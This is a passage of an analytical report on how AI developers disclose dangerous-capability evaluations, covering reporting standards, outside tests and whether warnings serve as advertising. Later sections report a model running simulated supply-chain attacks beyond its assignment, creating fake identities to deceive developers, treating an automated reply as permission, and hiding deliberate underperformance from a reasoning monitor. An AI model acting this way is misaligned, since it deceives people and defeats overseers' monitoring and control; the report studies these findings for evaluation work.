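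- **Relevance:** the threat that the test concerns, the scores that would suggest or exclude danger, and an example question with an answer.
- **Construction and grading:** the number and type of questions, who wrote the answer key, who or what graded the answers, and how often graders agreed.
- **Elicitation:** the version of the model, the safeguards that were on, and the methods used to get its best performance.
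- **Results:** scores, margins of error and the number of runs.
- **Comparison:** how well people did, who they were, and how much time and help they had.
- **Interpretation:** the conclusion, the evidence that would have changed it, how long staff had to consider the results, and any serious disagreements.

A system card gets half a point for meeting a criterion's minimum requirement and a full point for also meeting all or most of its other requirements. For uncertainty, for example, the minimum is a margin of error, and a full point also requires the number of runs. The score measures only reporting, so a developer could get full marks for thoroughly describing a bad test.

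STREAM lets developers black out hazardous parts of an example as long as readers can still see how hard the task is. McCaslin and colleagues give an invented sample that hides the pathogen, the modification and the laboratory steps, but shows the approximate length of the missing passages and places the question at the 54th percentile for difficulty. A developer can also withhold other details without losing marks if it gives them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and that body publicly vouches for them.

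Reed and colleagues applied the STREAM standard to the system cards for o3, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three analysts had helped write STREAM, but they sent their judgments to the companies for comment. The cards predate the standard, so the scores show what developers disclosed without it to follow. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were met at least partly by one or more cards, and eight of those were met fully. No single test met that many. The best-reported test in the o3 card met 11 of 20 applicable criteria at least partly, compared with 11 of 23 for Opus 4 and 5 of 19 for Gemini.

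No card met the other seven criteria. None gave an example question, a full account of elicitation, or the results that would have changed its conclusion. Safety risks and commercial value explain some of the missing detail about elicitation, but a company can say which results would have changed its conclusion without helping an attacker or a competitor. OpenAI's Astra card has since filled part of this gap by listing the scores that would suggest a High capability.

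### A trial report with only the hazards removed

STREAM does not yet cover uplift trials, though McCaslin and colleagues offer preliminary advice on them. The invented trial at the start of this report, with twelve volunteers in each group, illustrates how little information a developer would need to withhold. The details added here are also invented.

| Line of the report | Published | Withheld |
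|---|---|---|
| Threat | Science graduates trying to produce a known biological agent | The agent, and the steps where novices usually fail |
| Task | The task sheet, with technical terms blacked out | The blacked-out terms |
| Volunteers | Twelve in each group, assigned at random, with no laboratory experience in biology | Names |
| Conditions | Two days, web search for both groups, AI search results switched off for the comparison group | Nothing |
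| Model | A pre-release version without refusals, and how it differs from the released one | How staff removed the refusals |
| Grading | Three biologists for each plan, who did not know which group had written it, and how often they agreed | The wording of the rubric |
| Scores | All 24 individual scores, averages of 60% and 25%, and a standard deviation of 20 points in each group | Nothing |
| Uplift | A ratio of 2.4, with a 95% interval of about 1.5 to 3.9 | Nothing |
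| Serious errors | Three plans written with the model and none written without it avoided fatal errors | What the errors were |
| Decision rule | Stronger safeguards at a ratio of 2 or more, fixed before the trial | The sensitive parts of the threat model behind that number |
| Transcripts | The number and length of chats, and one heavily redacted example | Everything else |
| Outside check | A statement by an institute that read the full report | Nothing |

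The interval is the most useful line for judging the claim, and anyone can calculate it from the published scores. Dividing the standard deviation by the square root of 12 gives a standard error of about 5.8 points for each average, which is 10% of the model group's average and 23% of the comparison group's. The relative error of the ratio is therefore the square root of 0.10² + 0.23², or about 0.25. On a logarithmic scale, the interval extends 1.96 × 0.25 = 0.49 either way. Since e^0.49 is about 1.63, the limits are the ratio, 2.4, divided by 1.63 and multiplied by 1.63.

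A reader can then see that the result passed the developer's cut-off of 2 but that the true ratio could be lower, which supports a precautionary declaration better than an affirmative one. They can work this out without seeing any volunteer's plan.

Researchers already publish many of these lines. Zhang and colleagues reported that they had 57 participants, that the longest tasks allowed up to 13 hours, and which models people used. Novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, with a 95% interval of 2.63 to 6.87. They also said they could not rule out that the comparison group had secretly used AI. Researchers can also commit to an analysis in advance. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a trial of practical laboratory work in which the researchers registered their statistical plan before learning which participants had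 had AI help.

The Frontier Model Forum would keep more private than this. For uplift studies, it recommends publishing participants' backgrounds, their performance and the main findings, but sharing the detailed methods only with trusted experts or not at all.

### The case against publishing even a summary

The objection to publishing scores is that they make it easier for an attacker to choose among many models. The Opus 4 system card, for example, also gives the planning-trial score for Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released without ASL-3 protections. That score could have helped someone looking for a useful model with weaker protections.

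The Frontier Model Forum advises against drawing attention to models that are both especially good at producing harmful information and poorly protected. It allows researchers to leave out the name of a model that is not yet public, and suggests that they may decide to publish little more than an overall risk level when a model has crossed a threshold. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* also warns that published results could encourage investment in new weapons programmes.

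But far more people will see a headline about a model that could help make bioweapons than will read a table in a system card. Once a company has made that claim, the sample size and decision rule would give an attacker almost no further help in choosing a model. The objection is therefore a better reason to make no announcement than to make one with little evidence.

Attackers can also compare released models by trying them, and outside researchers publish comparisons. Zhang and colleagues named the models in their trial and reported that 89.6% of participants had little difficulty getting risky information despite the safeguards. That finding could encourage an attacker, but it also alerts the companies and the public to a problem. The risk is greater for models whose weights anyone can download, because users can remove the safeguards and the developer cannot recall the model.

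The Forum's approach would also leave the most alarming claims with the least public support. It reports that some experts want more openness when a developer claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability, while a crossed threshold can justify less. It gives no separate advice for precautionary declarations, where the developer claims neither that the model has the ability nor that it lacks it. There, a developer could answer much of the objection by delaying the scores of its less protected models until it had strengthened their safeguards. But readers of the Opus 4 card would then have lost the comparison with Sonnet 4, which helped to explain why Anthropic treated the two models differently.

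## What can outsiders check when the results stay private?

Outsiders can test a company's claims in several ways even when the company keeps most of its evidence private. The easiest way requires only the system card, and the most demanding requires the company's unredacted report. Some of the best-known outside tests of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra support a different claim from the one the model's developer made.

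### Reading a system card for consistency

Anyone can compare the numbers in different parts of a system card. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a post on a technology company's blog, compares Astra's 100% on ExploitBench, which uses old browser flaws, with its 39% on the version OpenAI rebuilt without them. Someone who saw only the 100% would overestimate how reliably Astra builds exploits for flaws that are new to it. Some of the gap may come from scoring, since ExploitBench scores generously and OpenAI describes the newer test's results as rates of successful exploits.

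Independent tests sometimes support a developer's reported score. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 55.8% on 322 virology questions from SecureBio, or 63.1% if refusals count as correct. Astra must therefore have refused about 7.3% of the questions, which means it scored about 60% (55.8 ÷ 92.7) on those it answered. SecureBio, which excludes refusals, tested a pre-release version and measured 57.8% on what appears to be the same set of questions. Because the two scores are so close, a large error in either is unlikely.

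A card can be consistent and still mislead, because the company chooses which results to include. Companies also edit their cards after publication. In September 2026 OpenAI corrected Astra's health benchmark scores, which a misconfigured test had distorted, and recorded the correction in a change log. Without a log, readers would notice such a change only if somebody had saved the earlier version.

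### Rerunning public benchmarks

If a benchmark is public and the model is available, outsiders can rerun the test to check the score, provided that the developer has described its set-up. Wan and colleagues found that AI companies tend to publish many evaluations but too little detail for others to reproduce them. The average score on their transparency index fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, with OpenAI down 14 points and Anthropic down five. The researchers changed many of the indicators between the two editions, so the drop may partly reflect different questions.

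Small differences in method can produce different scores even when no one has made a mistake. OpenAI's card lists 869 challenges in the benchmark ExploitGym, while Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that it had 898 in June. Epoch AI averages a model's ExploitBench results over all its attempts, whereas OpenAI combines the best of five. OpenAI also replaced the public grader for a third benchmark, SEC-bench Pro, after deciding that the grader could not reliably identify which flaw a model had found.

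Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into a single index and compared Mythos Preview with the trend since early 2025. The model was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of one to five. This is good evidence of a jump in ability, although Epoch AI took many of the scores from developers and outside testers. The index is also weak evidence of how well models find new flaws, because most of the benchmarks measure how well they exploit known ones.

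Governments also rerun benchmarks. In 2026, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) itself published an evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. It concluded that the model trailed the American frontier by eight months, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. In contrast, the public learned about CAISI's work on the American companies' 2025 announcements mostly through those companies' system cards.

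### Testing the released model

Outsiders could not test Mythos Preview this way, because Anthropic never released it to the public. They can test Astra, but the ordinary version refuses advanced hacking requests. Charnock and colleagues warn that a released model's safeguards can hide its full capabilities, and that usage limits may stop testers from running it often enough to get a reliable result. The test also comes too late to affect the decision to release the model.

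Refusals can distort scores even when the developer runs the test, as they did in OpenAI's biology tests of Astra. An outsider who gets a poor result from the released model therefore can't tell whether the model lacks the ability or refusals lowered its score.

A good result is more informative, because the model without safeguards is presumably at least as capable. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, novices got useful help from AI models despite the safeguards. The trial could not measure any model's full capability, but it showed that the public had access to a good deal of it.

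### Trying to reproduce the Mythos findings

Outsiders couldn't run Mythos Preview, so some tried other models on the flaws it had found. The security startup Aisle claimed that some small models with public weights could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. If so, those flaws are weak evidence that Mythos Preview had a rare ability to find bugs.

Recognising a flaw is easier than finding one, though. A model that notices a fault when shown the faulty code might not have found it among millions of lines. But a defender with a cheap model could run it on every file, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, and the main problem would then be false alarms. A fair comparison would give each model the same unpatched software and the same budget, then count the real flaws and the false alarms.

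More evidence comes from curl, a widely used data transfer library that its maintainers had reportedly already scanned with several AI tools. Mythos Preview made five reports, of which one was a minor vulnerability and four were false alarms. The maintainers nonetheless said the model raised few false alarms, but the lead maintainer saw no sign that it was better at finding problems than the earlier tools. Curl is among the most heavily checked software in the world, so it is a demanding test but may have had few flaws left to find.

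Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was a major advance at building exploits but had a less clear advantage at finding flaws. Epoch AI thought the main improvements in finding flaws were fewer false alarms and better judgement of severity. This is narrower than Anthropic's claim, but it fits Anthropic's explanation that the model's skill at building exploits was a primary reason for withholding it. The small-model reproductions challenge the claim about finding flaws much more than the claim about exploiting them.

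### Waiting for patches and other public events

If Anthropic's claim of thousands of flaws is right, the number of publicly recorded vulnerabilities should rise. Epoch AI counted the high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities that 21 notable organisations added to the standard public catalogue. The total was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. Epoch AI expected the numbers to rise further because organisations often record flaws some time after finding them.

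The timing fits Anthropic's claim, but Project Glasswing also gave partners extensive free use of the model. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if companies had spent as much on running them. The partners' reports don't settle this. Mozilla compared Mythos Preview to elite security researchers but said it had found no new types of flaw. Palo Alto Networks said AI had done a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks, but it was describing several companies' models, including OpenAI's.

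Outsiders can't check the total number of flaws the partners have found. Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's testing work on Glasswing, said that partners had found "many thousands" of high-severity and critical flaws within weeks, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. He described the severity ratings as estimates. A flaw enters the catalogue only after a maintainer confirms it, so the public count will probably remain lower.

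In April, Anthropic also published cryptographic hashes, or digital fingerprints, of some of its unpublished reports so that the reports could be checked later.

1. Anthropic writes a report on a flaw and saves it as a file.
2. It runs the file through a hash function, a public formula that turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common one, always produces 64 characters.
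3. It publishes the string and keeps the report private.
4. Once the maintainers have had time to fix the flaw, it publishes the report.
5. Anyone can run the report through the same function and compare the result with the published string.

Changing a single letter of the report would produce a completely different string, and no one knows a practical way to write a different report that produces the same string. A match therefore proves that the report existed, word for word, when Anthropic published the string. In the meantime, the string reveals nothing useful about the flaw, as long as the report is too long or unpredictable to guess.

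A match between a published hash and a later report does not prove that the flaw was real. Only the maintainers or someone who tests the old version can confirm that. A match also does not prove that the model found the flaw without help, since a report written by a person would have a hash too. Matches can't support the claim of thousands of flaws, because Anthropic published hashes for only some of its reports. A company could publish a hundred hashes and later release only the ten most impressive reports. Outsiders can best guard against this by counting the hashes that still have no report after Anthropic's disclosure deadline.

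### Evaluators with special access

Outside evaluators can test a version of the model without safeguards, often before release. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access. At the lowest, evaluators can only send the model prompts and read its answers. At the middle level they can see some of its internal workings, and at the highest they can see all of them and train the model further. Each higher level also gives evaluators more information about the model. What they can check also depends on how much time they have. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the testing group Apollo had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5.

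AISI has published the most detailed outside tests of the 2026 models' hacking skills. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of AISI's expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, where a full takeover requires 32 steps and would take a person an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to achieve a full takeover. It completed an average of 22 steps across all its attempts, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6.

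AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, and it has since built a harder network called Zero Energy.

| Simulated network | Model | Complete takeovers |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, April test | 3 of 10 attempts |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version, May test | 6 of 10 attempts |
| Cooling Tower, which includes industrial equipment | Mythos Preview, April test | None |
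| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version, May test | 3 of 10 attempts |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | All completed runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra, a later model | 12 of 12 attempts |

Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reported the May results. Epoch AI says Glasswing partners had been using the newer version since April, so AISI's first results came from a weaker model than the one Anthropic had given them. The rise from three takeovers to six is weak evidence of improvement because each version had only ten attempts. If the two versions were equally good, a gap at least that large would appear by chance more than a third of the time. The first success on Cooling Tower and Epoch AI's wider comparison make a real improvement more likely.

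The mix-up over versions also affected comparisons with other companies' models. Several outlets, including The Decoder in *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had caught up with Mythos Preview. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on AISI's expert puzzles and Mythos Preview scored 68.6%. AISI had given Mythos Preview 73% in April, so a gap of under three points means little. Epoch AI thinks that people who called the two models equal were comparing GPT-5.5 with the earlier version of Mythos Preview.

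AISI's results support Anthropic's claim that Mythos Preview was a step up from earlier models, and they show that it could carry out a long attack by itself. They don't test Anthropic's most striking claim, that it could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser. AISI had planted attack paths in the early networks, which had no defenders to respond to an intrusion. AISI said it therefore could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems.

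### Outside tests of Astra

Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that by May the best models were outgrowing AISI's tests. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building a test called Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. In December, AISI announced that two had solved it.

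Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional research company, with separate systems for its offices, its administrators and its research. Its computers have automated protection, and its internal traffic is signed or encrypted. AISI did not plant a path through it. The models started with a connection to the network but no passwords, and their only instruction was to recover the administrator's password hash for the research systems. They designed experiments and built their own tools to do it. GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours and $429 per success, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and $168.

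Zero Energy is the closest published outside test of the attack condition in OpenAI's Critical threshold, which concerns new strategies against hardened targets. It supplies much of what OpenAI's own evidence lacked in September. AISI's results came three months after OpenAI had declared Astra Critical and put it on sale, so they can't explain why OpenAI made the declaration, but they make it more believable.

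The main doubt is whether the target was defended well enough. Nobody was monitoring the network or responding to the attacks, and AISI had turned off a Windows security feature that worked badly in the simulation. A misconfigured router also let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team.

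GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12, but a model with a 78% success rate would do the same about one time in twenty, so this record does not mean that it never fails. GPT-6 Astra's perfect record excludes any runs that ended early.

Before release, AISI also tested whether Astra would attack targets outside its assignment, with the model's cyber classifiers off. Astra completed a simulated supply chain attack, which plants malicious code in software that others use, in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra created fake identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. It often asked for permission and sometimes treated an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement as approval.

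This finding is about how Astra behaves, but the threshold concerns what it can do. The attacks show that Astra can run a deceptive operation, but they targeted simulated developers, not hardened systems. AISI also thought the model might have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation.

AISI's result complicates OpenAI's account of Astra's behaviour. Astra behaved better than Sol in OpenAI's own test with tempting targets outside the task, but worse in AISI's. OpenAI had built its test around the Hugging Face incident, and a model can learn to avoid one kind of trap without becoming more careful in general. OpenAI had already revised its card on 9 September to stress that finding no failures in its tests did not establish reliability in other settings. Without AISI's test, outsiders would have had little reason to doubt OpenAI's ranking of the two models.

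Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* is the closest outside check on Astra's ability to exploit real software. Its FrontierCyber suite tests whether a model can achieve security goals on current products, with no planted flaws.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Irregular's predictions of difficulty seem unreliable, because Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones, and Astra did better on hard than on medium. The improvement is still large in every group except Elite. Irregular concluded that attackers could use Astra to cause meaningful harm to real systems, but it saw no success against fully hardened ones.

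Irregular's own report gave details that OpenAI's summary lacked. OpenAI listed browsers and mobile phones among the products in which Astra had found zero-days. Irregular explained that it tested the browser with the sandbox switched off, so the attack alone would not have taken over a normal installation. The phone flaw let an app that could read text messages change or delete them. Both flaws are real, but less alarming than a reader of the system card might assume.

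Astra's results on outside biology tests were less dramatic. It earned the highest scores SecureBio had recorded on the virology test, but it only matched Sol on questions about human pathogens and scored six points lower than Sol on another test. These results are consistent with OpenAI's decision to keep treating its models as High, but they don't show that a novice could make a weapon.

### What even special access can miss

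Evaluators may also face a model that underperforms on purpose. OpenAI told Astra to do badly on questions about dangerous subjects and to hide that it was doing so. A program that read the model's written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of its deliberately wrong answers, compared with nearly all of Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model doing this. The result is not evidence that Astra underperforms without being told to, but it does mean that outside testers can be less sure that a low score reflects a model's real ability, especially if they see only its answers.

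AISI separately examined Astra's reasoning and found that the model had abilities that could help it evade monitoring. AISI did not have enough time to finish testing how Astra behaved on longer tasks, and it made no claim about whether the model evaded monitors.

Evaluators also need the developer's permission to publish their findings. A 2025 study of safety frameworks by Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies on whether they promise not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings, and all twelve scored zero. The score covers only written promises, and AISI, Irregular and SecureBio have all published results that a developer might have preferred to leave out. But a reader who sees no outside report can't tell whether nobody tested the model or the developer kept the results private.

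### Reviewers of unredacted reports

A reviewer who reads the company's full internal report can check how it got from its evidence to its decision. Anthropic sets rules for such reviews in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in July 2026. Every three to six months, it publishes a Risk Report on the dangers of its models and its measures against them.

Section 3.5 of the policy allows Anthropic to redact material to comply with the law or to protect its intellectual property, the public or someone's privacy, among other reasons. Anthropic promises to keep redactions to a minimum, disclose each one and try to give a brief reason. Readers can therefore see where something is missing, which they usually can't in a system card, but they can't tell whether the missing passage would have changed their minds.

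Under section 3.6, outside reviewers get the full report with only the redactions that the law requires or that protect Anthropic's legal rights. Anthropic sends it to them within a week of giving it to its board and asks for public comments within 30 days. The reviewers assess whether the evidence is sufficient and how good the reasoning is, and they identify where they disagree. They also judge whether the redactions are reasonable and whether any matter to those disagreements. They must protect confidential information, but Anthropic says it will not otherwise restrict what they publish. This comes close to the promise that no company in the 2025 study had made.

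The reviewers need experience testing for dangerous capabilities and must not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their income or reputation. Neither they nor their organisation may have a financial interest in Anthropic.

The policy requires such a review only when the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and the redactions are so significant that readers of the public version could not properly judge the report's conclusions. Anthropic's leaders, its board or its Long-Term Benefit Trust decide whether the redactions are that significant. A model that reached only a biological weapons threshold would not trigger a review, and neither would one like Mythos Preview, which Anthropic restricted because of its hacking skills. If the Trust requests a review in another case, that review may be private.

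Even a thorough reviewer would be checking a report that Anthropic wrote. The policy promises reviewers that report and some answers to follow-up questions, but not access to the model. Anthropic calls this arrangement an experiment. Reviewers could find weak reasoning or an unjustified cut-off, but they couldn't discover that Anthropic had left out a test unless something in the report pointed to it.

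Companies have already shown confidential material to outsiders less formally. Anthropic did so with its assessment of Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI shared its detailed scenarios for biological attacks with a few trusted reviewers. In both cases, the public learned the outsiders' views mainly from the company. MCNAIR published its own review of Mythos 5.1, but it could not regrade the tests behind Anthropic's decision without the private evidence.

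Evaluators embedded in a company could see more than either kind of reviewer. They could watch staff run the tests, see discarded runs and ask why staff chose a particular cut-off. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting such evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same. The public would benefit only if the evaluators could publish their findings without the company's approval.

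## Do the announcements work as advertising?

Until outside evaluators can publish what they see inside the companies, the public mostly has to take a developer's word for how dangerous its model is. Critics say this benefits developers. Customers and investors pay for powerful models, and calling a model dangerous also implies that it is powerful. If the evidence is private, a company can make that claim with little risk, because hardly anyone can show that it is false.

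An announcement can work as advertising even if it is honest. Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that warnings about AI can be alarming and good advertising at once, "intentional or not". Serazio, a professor of communication, was writing about warnings of human extinction, but the reasoning applies to capability thresholds too. Some critics go further and accuse companies of knowingly exaggerating the danger to get attention. That accusation needs more evidence than the fact that a warning attracts customers.

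### Who makes the charge

Most of the criticism followed Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, from deeplearning.ai's newsletter, said that Anthropic's caution might be justified but had "elements of a publicity stunt". It argued that a company whose model outperforms its rivals' has little to lose by creating a buzz while it prepares to sell the model.

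Heidy Khlaaf made a more specific complaint. She is a former OpenAI safety engineer and now chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group that campaigns for AI regulation. In a news article that the AI Now Institute (2026) excerpted, she noted that Anthropic had given no comparison with existing security tools and no false-positive rates. She also argued that Anthropic had presented the lack of a public release as a public service when it actually stopped experts from checking the company's claims. In June she called the announcement "a marketing post", according to a Guardian article that the institute lists.

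Her point about missing figures is fair, and Schneier and Lie raised it too. The complaint about checking goes too far if it means no independent body could test the model, because AISI tested it in April and published the results. But Anthropic chose who got access, and most academic researchers didn't get it.

Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes about technology and work, objected in *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?* that Anthropic had made gradual progress look like a sudden leap. He pointed out that researchers had reported in 2024 that GPT-4 could exploit 87% of the known flaws they gave it, and that Anthropic had already used Claude Opus 4.6 to find more than 500 zero-days. He considered Mythos's higher score on the CyberGym benchmark solid but incremental progress.

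This argument works better for finding flaws than for exploiting them, which is where Mythos Preview was furthest ahead of Opus 4.6. Newport also cited two experiments in which small models had found the same flaws as Mythos Preview. A commenter pointed out that both were the same experiment by Aisle, in which the models were given the faulty code and sometimes hints as well. Newport's advice to discount companies' claims until someone has verified them independently is sensible, but he did not apply it to the companies whose claims supported his argument.

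The lead developer of curl, the heavily checked data transfer library, was offered access to Mythos Preview and then received a scan that someone else had run. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), a post on his blog daniel.haxx.se, he concluded that the hype had been "primarily marketing". Earlier AI tools had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in curl over eight to ten months, while the Mythos Preview report listed about twenty bugs. He acknowledged that the earlier tools were used when there were more easy bugs to find, and that Mythos Preview might do much better on other software.

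The harshest criticism came from flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, a polemical blog post about the model's system card. It pointed out that the success rate on the Firefox test fell from 72.4% to 4.4% when Anthropic removed the two easiest bugs to exploit, and complained that none of Anthropic's partners had confirmed a specific finding. Mozilla has since answered that complaint by reporting that Firefox 150 fixed 271 vulnerabilities found by Mythos Preview, according to LWN's *Firefox*. The drop to 4.4% is a better argument, because the 72.4% figure became the famous result. But Anthropic published the lower figure in its own system card, and a company set on deceiving people could have left it out.

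Other sceptics disagreed about what Anthropic had done wrong. Planet Earth and Beyond's *Claude Mythos Probably Isn't What You Think It Is* quotes the AI researcher Gary Marcus as feeling that "we were played" and the investor David Sacks as accusing Anthropic of a history of "scare tactics". It also quotes Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, as calling the claims "BS from self-delusion". Marcus and Sacks were suggesting manipulation, whereas LeCun's remark implies that Anthropic believed its own warnings.

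### The precedent of GPT-2

Critics often compare Mythos Preview to GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI withheld the full model, saying that people could use it to produce disinformation and spam. It published a much smaller version and a paper, but not the training data or code. Critics accused OpenAI of hyping the model and of preventing other researchers from checking its results.

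OpenAI then released larger versions in stages, partly to see whether anyone misused them. Two graduate students at Brown University published a replica of the full model in August, and OpenAI released the original in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The Straits Times' *AI's doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing* argues that the episode only made people more curious about what OpenAI was building.

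GPT-2 turned out to be harmless, but OpenAI could not have been sure of that in February. In *Claude Mythos*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that the delay was justified because OpenAI didn't know how easily produced text would affect systems that relied on text. The staged release was a reasonable way to find out. It shows that OpenAI's worries about this model were exaggerated, though it can't show whether the delay prevented any harm.

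Whether withholding GPT-2 helped OpenAI commercially is less clear than critics suggest. OpenAI had no product to sell in early 2019, so the publicity could mainly have helped it to attract staff and money. Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019, but there is no evidence that the withheld model influenced that decision. Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, worked on GPT-2 as a senior researcher at OpenAI. A defender could say that he was warning about models before he had a company to promote, though a critic could reply that he learned from GPT-2 how much attention such warnings attract.

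GPT-2 is a closer parallel to the biology announcements than to Mythos Preview. Anthropic could test Mythos Preview's exploits directly, but no laboratory test can settle how much harm disinformation will do, because that depends on what large numbers of people choose to do with the text.

### When an announcement carries information

Economists have long studied a similar problem in markets, where sellers usually know more about their products than buyers do. They call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it and nobody can verify it. Cheap talk can be informative if the speaker and the listener want the same thing. But a buyer has little reason to believe a seller who says a product is excellent, because every seller would say it.

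An action can be more convincing than a claim. In 1973 the economist Michael Spence explained how an action can reveal what a person knows if a pretender would find it too burdensome. His example was education. If capable workers find it easier to get a degree than less capable ones do, employers can learn something from the degree even if the course taught nothing useful.

Suppose a developer with an ordinary model would gain attention worth 10 by falsely claiming that the model is dangerous. If the claim commits the developer to nothing, the net gain is 10. If the developer's safety framework then requires it to spend 4 on safeguards, the net gain is still 6. If the safeguards cost 15, the developer loses 5 and would do better to keep quiet.

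That makes a false claim less likely, but it also discourages a true one, because a developer with a dangerous model would gain the same 10 and pay the same 15. Such a developer will announce the danger only if it expects silence to cost more than announcing, for example because it would lose 20 in lawsuits and lost trust if criminals misused an unprotected model.

| Choice | Developer with an ordinary model | Developer with a dangerous model |
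|---|---|---|
| Stay silent and add no safeguards | 0 | −20 |
| Announce danger, with safeguards costing 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Announce danger, with safeguards costing 15 | −5 | −5 |

When safeguards cost 4, both developers make the announcement, so outsiders learn nothing from it. When safeguards cost 15, only the developer with the dangerous model does, so outsiders can believe the claim without seeing the evidence.

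With these numbers, expensive safeguards also have a drawback. If the harm would fall mostly on strangers and the developer expected to lose only 2 from misuse, it would stay silent about a dangerous model rather than lose 5 by announcing it. A rule that makes announcements more believable can therefore make them rarer. This matters most for biological weapons, whose victims may have no connection to the company. Critics who look only for exaggerated claims can miss a developer that keeps its model just below the threshold to avoid the expense.

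The risk of exposure also deters lying. In the example with safeguards costing 4, suppose a developer caught lying would lose 30. Lying is worthwhile only if the chance of being caught is below 20%, since 20% of 30 is the 6 the developer stands to gain. Mowshowitz makes an informal version of this argument about Mythos Preview. He accepted Anthropic's word partly because it had demonstrated many bugs and leading technology companies were cooperating with it, and he thought a false claim would "quickly and obviously backfire".

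A precautionary declaration is much harder to prove false than a claim that a model is dangerous. If a company says that it cannot rule out a danger, later proof that the model is harmless does not contradict it. An outsider would need to show that the company already had the evidence to rule the danger out when it made the statement. The cautious wording is more honest about what companies know, but it also carries less risk for a company that wants attention.

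In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that, when a seller can prove its claims, sceptical buyers should assume the worst about anything it leaves out. Suppose three developers have evidence that deserves scores of 90, 60 and 30. If all three keep their evidence private, outsiders assume each deserves the average, 60. The developer with 90 therefore publishes, and outsiders lower their estimate for the other two to 45. The developer with 60 then publishes as well, and outsiders can infer that the remaining one has the weakest evidence.

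Withholding evidence is a bad sign only if publishing it has no downside, outsiders know it exists, and the company can't publish a false version. Publishing volunteers' plans for a biological weapon could help an attacker, so outsiders shouldn't treat their absence as a bad sign. Publishing the number of volunteers and the score that would have triggered stronger safeguards has almost no downside, so their absence is more suspicious.

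OpenAI left out its cut-off scores for ChatGPT agent, for example. They might have shown that the model was far below the High threshold, which would support the claim that the announcement was advertising. They might equally have shown that the earlier o3 had already passed the threshold, which would suggest that OpenAI had acted too slowly. Outsiders can reasonably suspect that the scores were awkward for OpenAI, but they can't assume that the scores made the model look weaker than OpenAI implied.

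### What the companies paid

The signalling argument depends on costs that the companies would have avoided if they had made no claim.

| Announcement | Costs linked to it | Could outsiders prove the claim false? | Would customers pay for the dangerous skill? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Classifiers and more than 100 security controls | Hardly, because it is precautionary | No, though it implies wider scientific ability |
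| ChatGPT agent | Training to refuse requests, and two layers of monitoring | Hardly, because it is precautionary | No, though it implies wider scientific ability |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Risky requests sent to a weaker model | Hardly, because it is precautionary | Yes, for security work |
| Claude Mythos Preview | No public sales, free use for partners and $4 million in donations | Largely, through patches and outside tests | Yes, for security work |
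| GPT-6 Astra | Slower development, a delayed training run and blocks on advanced hacking | Partly, through outside tests | Yes, for security work |

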